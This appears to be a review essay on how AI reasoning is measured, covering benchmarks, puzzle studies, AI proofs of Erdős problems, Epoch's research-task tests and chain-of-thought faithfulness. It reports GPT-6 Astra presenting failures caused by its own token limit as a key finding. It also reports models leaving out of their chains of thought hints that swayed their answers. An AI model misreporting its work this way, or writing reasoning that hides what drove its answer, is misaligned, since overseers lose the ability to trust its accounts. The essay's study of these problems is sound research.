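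Zimmerman and colleagues also think the results expose faults in benchmarks. Llama 3 scores 79.5% on MMLU and 93.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, yet it made no measurable progress on the hardest translation. They regard weak construct validity in at least some benchmarks as the most likely explanation, because much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction from meaning. This argument is less convincing than their main result, because the translation also requires a model to use digits and punctuation in unfamiliar ways, and this version of Llama had no training in following instructions. Its failure doesn't show how it answered the science questions. All the models tested are also old. Current models can probably follow the rules that these models could, but the older models' failures are a poor guide to what current models would get wrong.

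### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average score can hide unreliability, because a model that usually gets easy questions right may still sometimes fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Images accompany 316 of the questions.

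The researchers selected questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so failures are probably more common on this test than in everyday use. They kept an original only if at least three out of four people solved it without a calculator or other aids. People answered the final set of "easy" originals correctly 90.8% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best scored 96% to 98% on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to answer correctly on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, or 16 tries in all.

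| Model | Single try | All four tries at a question | All 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Small error rates add up quickly over repeated tries. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 16 in a row right is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top five models averaged about 86% when they had to succeed 16 times, so they were much more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent.

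A model's errors on repeated tries at the same question are not independent, because some questions are much harder for it than others. A model that always fails the same three questions in a hundred and never fails the rest scores 97% whether it must answer each question correctly once or five times in a row. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing on each try also scores 97% on a single try, but only 86% when all five tries must succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the first model in that its score hardly fell when it had to answer each question correctly four times, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to about 91.5%.

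Kelly and colleagues therefore calculate consistency separately for each question. They ran every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. They multiply the results for the four questions in a family, then average over all 136 families. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 1 to 1/3.

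This strict rule separates models that look similar on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the single-try score and by 29.4 points on consistency, though 4.4 points of the larger gap came from refusals. Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, and different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, a single question accounted for 78 of the 89 failed runs. A general lack of spatial ability would not explain why the other three questions accounted for only 11.

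About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The benchmark therefore mainly measures visual perception. Only 18 of its families tested reasoning and language, and the best consistency score on those was 88.9%, with an error range of 72% to 100%.

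A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, is more relevant to reasoning. In these, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle even though a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. But the results don't show that models are less reliable than people at easy questions, because nobody asked people to answer the same questions repeatedly. People were also least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

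### Running out of questions

A test is saturated when the top models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected published results on 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and another 32% from 2024. A top score of 80% doesn't mean a test is saturated, since the test can still separate a model that scores 80% from one that scores 95%. But these results do show how quickly models catch up with new tests. Companies also tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, which makes progress harder to follow.

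As models improve, test makers usually write harder questions, but Marro and colleagues argue that people will soon be unable to do so. A useful question must have a definite answer, be too hard for the best models to solve reliably, and take a person only reasonable effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly needed months to produce the few hundred problems in FrontierMath. With even harder problems, people may not be able to check a proposed answer or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one.

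This argument is weaker for mathematics that a proof checker can verify. The checker tests every step, so people only need to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement expresses what they meant. This holds even when a model writes a formal proof too long for people to inspect, although Marro and colleagues object that people then have to trust the model. The argument is harder to answer in most other subjects, which have no such checker.

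Marro and colleagues propose having models write the questions and look for errors in one another's answers. A model writes a question and its own answer. If another model shows that the question is flawed or the answer is wrong, the researchers discard the question. Otherwise the other models answer it, and the model that wrote it must either accept each answer or point to a specific error. An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown that it is wrong. A panel of models judges each alleged error, and if the panel disagrees, people decide. These people need to check only one step or counterexample, which they may be able to do even when they couldn't follow the whole solution.

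A statistical model uses the results to estimate how good each language model is at answering and at setting questions. The probability that model b successfully answers a question set by model a is σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Here β is b's strength at answering, α is a's strength at setting questions, and δ is the extra difficulty of the question.

In a trial with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, people had to settle only 61 disputes. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. High correlations were easier to reach because four of the models were strong and four were weak. A method that separated the two groups but ranked the models at random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76.

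The method's main weakness is that a wrong answer can survive because every critic missed the error. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 4.2% of pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. This check can't find errors that all the models share.

The method also requires errors that a judge can verify, such as a false step in a proof. Marro and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and caution against extending it to subjects where judges can't verify errors in this way. If a model argued that the daughter finishing her father's boat was not committing the sunk cost fallacy, a critic could object, but there might be no single step the judges could check to settle the matter.

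## Problem solving, from puzzles to open research problems

Problem-solving tests range from puzzles that a child could follow to questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Models have failed at some of the puzzles and solved some of the open problems, so both kinds of result need careful interpretation.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

The most disputed puzzle study is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks partly because of contamination. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better, so the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. The puzzle prompts contain all the rules a solver needs, and a simulator can check every move.

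In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg. After moving the largest disk, the solver must move the n − 1 disks again, on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, with T(1) = 1, which works out as:

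T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. The same method solves every size, so adding disks only makes the answer longer.

The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of actors and agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

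Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with close counterparts that don't write a long chain of thought. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero for all of them. For Claude on Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

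Two further results suggested that the puzzles' difficulty alone did not explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chain of thought became shorter, although it usually had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

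### What the collapse measured

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an early reply, objects that some answers were too long to write out, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Its acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The objection about length is right for the largest towers. Each move must name a disk and two pegs, which takes at least three tokens, so a fifteen-disk solution needs more than 98,000 tokens. With brackets and commas, a move might take ten tokens, and solutions for thirteen or more disks would then exceed the limit. A score of zero at those sizes is not evidence about reasoning. But at ten tokens a move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600. A model could still run out of room by working through the moves several times before answering, but the chains of thought were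 getting shorter at that point. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their limits, and so presumably give up on an answer that won't fit, which is believable for fifteen disks but much less so for eight.

Small slips could explain more of the Tower of Hanoi results. If a model made random mistakes on 1% of its moves, and a single mistake spoiled the solution, it would solve five disks 73% of the time (0.99³¹), eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Its accuracy would appear to collapse suddenly even though its error rate per move stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate, it would come after about the same number of moves in both.

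The objection about impossible puzzles applies to the river crossing. The boat held three people in puzzles with four or more pairs, which makes six or more pairs impossible to solve, so failing those puzzles is not a mistake. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and it typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of larger river crossings in training. That does not easily explain the failures with three pairs, because this is the traditional version of the old jealous husbands puzzle.

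The river crossing also supports the remaining objection, since a model that almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi failed this 11-move puzzle. The tower requires a long answer but hardly any search once the solver knows the method. The *Comment* therefore recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a short program that prints the moves, and asks "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". A model that wrote a correct program would have shown that it understood the puzzle. If it then made a mistake at move 140 when writing out the moves itself, it would be unreliable, which also matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, says he wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not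 anyone calls that reasoning.

All the models in the Apple study are now obsolete. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong and came from a quirk in how those models were trained, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the fault. He has an obvious interest in defending OpenAI's models, though he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning in AI at Arizona State University, thinks newer models have raised the limit unevenly but not removed it. A rerun could test both views if it kept adding disks and allowed outputs long enough for the full answer. If Bubeck is right, current models should at least follow a method given in the prompt well past eight disks.

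### Right answers from the wrong rule

On Tower of Hanoi, a model can know the right method and still produce a wrong answer. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues found the opposite problem in a Santa Fe Institute study, described in Quanta Magazine, that gave reasoning models visual analogy puzzles. The models did very well, but sometimes by relying on "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the ideas the puzzles were meant to test.

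Suppose each worked example shows two shapes and then only the smaller one, and the larger shape is always red. A solver that removes the red shape will match every example without considering size. The error appears only when the larger shape is blue. If every test puzzle also has a large red shape, the solver gets full marks.

The benchmark's makers designed it carefully, but it still allowed shortcuts, so careful design alone isn't enough to prevent them. To check for shortcuts, a tester can change the colours, as other researchers changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, or ask the model to state its rule and apply it to new cases. Mitchell cares about this because people want to rely on these systems where nobody can check the answer, and there a model that was right for the wrong reason may well be wrong next time.

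### The unit distance problem

A shortcut of this kind is much less worrying when a model proves something new, because the proof has to hold in every case it covers and there is no published solution the model could have memorised.

According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 square grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. In a large grid, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs.

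A finer grid gives more pairs. If five steps along a row make one unit, a point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 1. Four of them lie along its row and column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which puts them also five steps away in a straight line, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives about 6n pairs. With still finer grids and well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs per point grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

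Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than a grid, and that the number of pairs could be at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, reports that for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. However small δ is, these arrangements have more pairs than any grid when n is large enough. The original proof did not give an explicit value for δ.

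According to Quanta, the model is a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for this problem, and it solved the problem in one shot. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, reports that the result came up during OpenAI's usual evaluations. When Quanta asked Bubeck whether the model had used outside help, such as the proof checker Lean, he replied that it reasons as a human would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason. OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought rather than the raw version. Two experts prepared the summary with Codex, another OpenAI system, so outsiders can't see how many false starts the model made or how it abandoned them.

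People contributed mostly before and after the proof. Erdős posed the question, and eighty years of failed attempts had shown that it was hard and worth answering. Mathematicians read the proof before the announcement. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes two of them. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

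How mathematicians responded to the proof is also evidence about the quality of its reasoning. Quanta describes the proof as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes another counterexample that people constructed soon afterwards. They did almost all of the work themselves, but were directly inspired by the model's proof. Besides being correct, the proof contained ideas that specialists could use elsewhere, which is close to what people usually mean when they credit a mathematician with insight.

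### More proofs, and what they establish

Aaronson reports that a few days later a Google DeepMind team used AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine more of Erdős's problems, with proofs in Lean. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on their main questions. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of them, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he feels the importance of the August results "in my bones", as he had not with earlier ones. A proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, followed in the autumn, as did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified.

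A correct proof establishes its theorem and shows that the system could produce the proof at least once. For an open problem, this is significant because nobody could have leaked the answer to the model, and a system does not produce a long argument by luck when every step has to follow. Parts of the argument may have appeared in the training data, but parts of a human mathematician's proof may also have appeared in papers they had read.

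Lean can certify a proof that few people have read. Linford (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof while the 1,147-page written version remained unreleased. A Lean certificate settles whether the result is true, but people need a readable version to tell whether the argument contains a new idea or a very large number of routine steps.

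AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, and Kambhampati points out that many of the strongest AI systems surround a model with ordinary software that guides it and verifies its output. The successes of such systems are good evidence of what the combination can do, but weaker evidence of what the model would do alone. The unit distance proof is therefore the more interesting case for studying a model's own reasoning.

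Published proofs give little idea of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI put the cost of each August solution at under $2,000, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would suggest a far more reliable problem solver than ten from a thousand.

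A checker also makes a low success rate tolerable. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 300, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. Someone with a proof checker can run 300 attempts, discard the failures and announce a theorem. No such checker exists for the question of whether the daughter is committing the sunk cost fallacy by finishing her father's boat. Even if three of 300 answers contain an excellent argument, a reader has to judge which three. Nothing in Quanta's account suggests that the unit distance proof came from a search like this, but the possibility is worth considering whenever a company reports successes without the number of attempts.

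Developers can also use automatic checks during training. Kambhampati thinks this helps to explain why reasoning models have improved so steadily at mathematics and programming, where developers can check whether a proof is correct or code runs. A developer training a model to draw better conceptual distinctions would have no comparable signal. Skill at proofs might carry over to this anyway, as it sometimes seems to in people, but evaluators can't establish that from the proofs alone.

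They also do not show that a model can choose a good problem. Erdős's questions were attractive targets because he had already found problems that were short, precise and deep. In less mathematical subjects, much of the difficulty is finding such a problem.

### Proofs without understanding

Mathematicians and computer scientists now face a version of this question about one another. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work, nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and name their authors.

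For decades, a correct proof of a hard theorem was good evidence that its author understood the subject, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. The committee now asks for a separate explanation, which restores part of Turing's oral examination but leaves out the examiner's unexpected questions. An author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and sceptical viewers of a recording cannot ask what happens if an assumption is dropped.

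### Ordinary research work

Most research is less dramatic work, such as deciding what to measure, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and explaining the result to others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

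*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its later steps may have been competent, but the finding reflected the token limit it had set.

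The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

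The failure on every task overstates how weak the models are. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten only about one time in seven. Some of the requirements also concern Epoch's taste, which has little to do with reasoning. In October, for example, Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of the house style. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and removing tasks that models have mastered tends to leave the ones they fail.

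*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The benchmark is designed to measure experimental taste, defined as the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code so that programming skill doesn't decide the outcome. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in all.

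Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions and without AI assistance in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

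The score used is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert's run ended after 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, the best of 20 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly from task to task. The averages are geometric, so a model ten times as efficient as the expert on one task but half as efficient on another would average √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary.

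### Why the two results differ

A model could beat experts on TasteVal and fail every task at Epoch without either test being wrong. TasteVal compares a model's work with people's work, which may also have had faults. Epoch's standard is absolute, so good work with one serious flaw still fails.

The larger difference is the feedback available. In TasteVal, a model receives a score after each submission, usually within ten minutes, and that score is a good guide to the final one, so a poor idea wastes only some computing time. A researcher at Epoch gets no such score after each draft. To examine how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores on four of their tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models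 at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a loss of about half is what one would expect if much of the models' success came from being able to check their ideas.

The two tests also found a similar weakness in both models, which could run experiments but were careless in interpreting the results. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it had little basis for telling a real improvement from noise. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget was of the same general kind.

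Models showed little sign in TasteVal of the originality that impressed mathematicians in May. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none with a structural component that was new to the literature, and none among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, as 72% combined existing methods and 20% only tuned an existing recipe. The result is therefore limited evidence about the models' originality. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for inventing anything.

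In a separate Epoch test, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test compared the models with a single successful technique. It left out human researchers' failed attempts to invent training methods, although most of their attempts fail too.

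The unit distance problem was a precise question, and a correct answer could be recognised. Epoch's research tasks had neither of these features, so a model had to judge whether its own work was good enough. Hong found that the models judged this poorly and preferred their own output to better work by people.

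## What a model's written reasoning shows

Someone who can't check a model's answer may try to check the reasoning behind it. Reasoning models often write chains of thought several pages long, which seems to make this easy. Whether that text is good evidence depends on two separate properties. The text is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer, and it contributes to the answer if a different text would have led the model to a different answer.

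A chain of thought can contribute to a model's answer without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a model advises a firm to abandon an unfinished production line, writing that finishing it would cost 3 million and bring in only 2 million. If a researcher changes the 3 million to 1 million and the model then recommends finishing, the text contributes to the answer. But the prompt may also have mentioned that the firm's owner wants to abandon the line, and the model may have picked an argument to suit the owner. In that case the text would not be faithful, even though it contributes. A model could also find the answer before writing anything and then accurately describe how it did so, in which case the text would be faithful but would not have affected the answer.

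### Hints that models leave out

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

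Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the chain of thought was found to acknowledge the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% for the hint about the answer key, but only 35.5% for the hint about the model's own supposed earlier answer.

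The exact rates are not very reliable. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the judge more lenient. A second scoring method, which started with a search for phrases such as "professor believes", gave 97.3% for the professor hint, while Claude's scoring gave 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention the professor without acknowledging that the answer depends on his opinion. Young also ran each question only once per hint, and an unsure model may change its answer for reasons other than the hint. Still, the tests show that reasoning models often leave out something that influenced their answers.

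Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful, though no short text could list everything that influenced a network. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question to see whether models would mention a hint if given more attempts. With the professor hint, the small model Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This supports their objection less than it appears to, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally reads one chain of thought. Extra attempts made little difference to the small models when the hint was a tag in the question's metadata.

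Their other experiment is more informative. Let x be the question and x′ the same question with a hint, and let c and c′ be the chains of thought a model writes for each. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the chain of thought the model had written with the hint present. They used only chains that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, these chains still made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models they tested, so the hint had influenced the answer through the text. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such chains are not purely rationalisations after the fact. But an argument written to justify the hinted answer would have the same indirect effect, so the result is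 stronger evidence that the text influences the answer than that the text is faithful.

### Dots instead of words

Text can help a model reach an answer for reasons other than its meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny network, with 34 million weights, to say whether any three strings of digits in a list added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, a network that answered immediately scored 66%, which was close to chance. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the score was 100%.

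The dots contain no information, but the network does some computation at each one. At one dot it can add the first and second items on the list, at another the first and third, and so on. At the final position it can check whether a third item completes any of these sums. This works because the sums don't depend on one another. When each step depends on the result of the previous one, dots are much less useful, because the network can't write down a partial result and read it back.

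The network also needed special training, in which half the examples had the sums written out instead of dots. A network trained only on dots did no better than one that answered immediately. In earlier tests, dots did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. Some newer models benefit a little without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Models can therefore do useful computation while processing meaningless text, but these gains are too small to suggest that ordinary chains of thought are mostly filler.

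### Steps borrowed from other mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on steps that were meaningful but belonged to the wrong problem. The group, which includes Kambhampati, used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and a standard search method called A*. At each stage, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Because A* follows fixed rules, a program can check every line of a written search, which is impossible for a chain of thought in English.

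The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The training data for one model contained only the mazes and their solutions. For another, it also included the correct A* search for each maze, and for a third, a search from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| Written steps in training | Mazes like those in training | Unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
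|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Search from another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The third model never wrote a valid search for the maze it was given, yet it solved slightly more mazes than the model trained on correct searches. With a different type of training maze, its advantage was much larger, at 89.1% to 56.2%. When the researchers swapped only some of the searches, accuracy first fell, then rose as they swapped more. They suggest that consistent training text matters more than correct text.

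The researchers changed the text the models learned from, rather than replacing a trained model's steps just before it answered. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to solve mazes while writing irrelevant steps, but not that the model trained on correct searches ignored what it wrote. The models were also small and had learned only mazes. The researchers report broadly similar results from further training an existing language model with 8 billion weights, though they caution that they don't know what that model had already learned.

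In a later stage of the experiment, closer to how developers train reasoning models, the researchers trained the models further, rewarding correct solutions and ignoring the written steps. In the model trained on correct searches through the second type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corresponding model for the first type, the searches remained about 98% valid. Training for correct answers can therefore make the written steps less accurate, but it doesn't always. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that this kind of training encourages faithful chains of thought.

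### Which steps matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimated how much each step contributes in models that people actually use. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

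score = ½(|a₁ − a₀| + |b₁ − b₀|)

Here a₁ and a₀ are the probabilities with the original step and the altered step when the earlier text is intact, and b₁ and b₀ are the same probabilities when the earlier text is altered. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, which means changing it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of the decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left its accuracy largely unchanged, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so at least part of the text contributes to the answer.

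The score probably exaggerates how much of the rest is decoration. If a model had to answer immediately after an early step in a long solution, it would often fail whether or not the researchers had changed that step. The step would then score near zero even if everything after it depended on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. The deletion test doesn't remove this doubt, because the shortened text may still contain results that the deleted steps helped the model reach.

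### Answers without written steps

Researchers can also test what a model can do without writing any steps. *nocot-bench*, a benchmark published in September 2026, requires models to answer immediately. *The NCRI domains* describes the tasks, which include evaluating nested arithmetic expressions and tracking a number through up to 12 conditional changes. The benchmark combines the results into one index, on which ten more points double a model's odds of solving tasks of any given difficulty. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model ten points higher has a 67% chance, and one twenty points higher has an 80% chance.

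Another measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the horizon had doubled roughly every year without a chain of thought and every few months with one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. A reader commenting on the post objected that the upper limit assumes Astra would fail every task longer than those available, when it might succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. Human time is also only a rough measure of how much reasoning a task requires, because people may spend much of it on calculations that a network can do in parallel.

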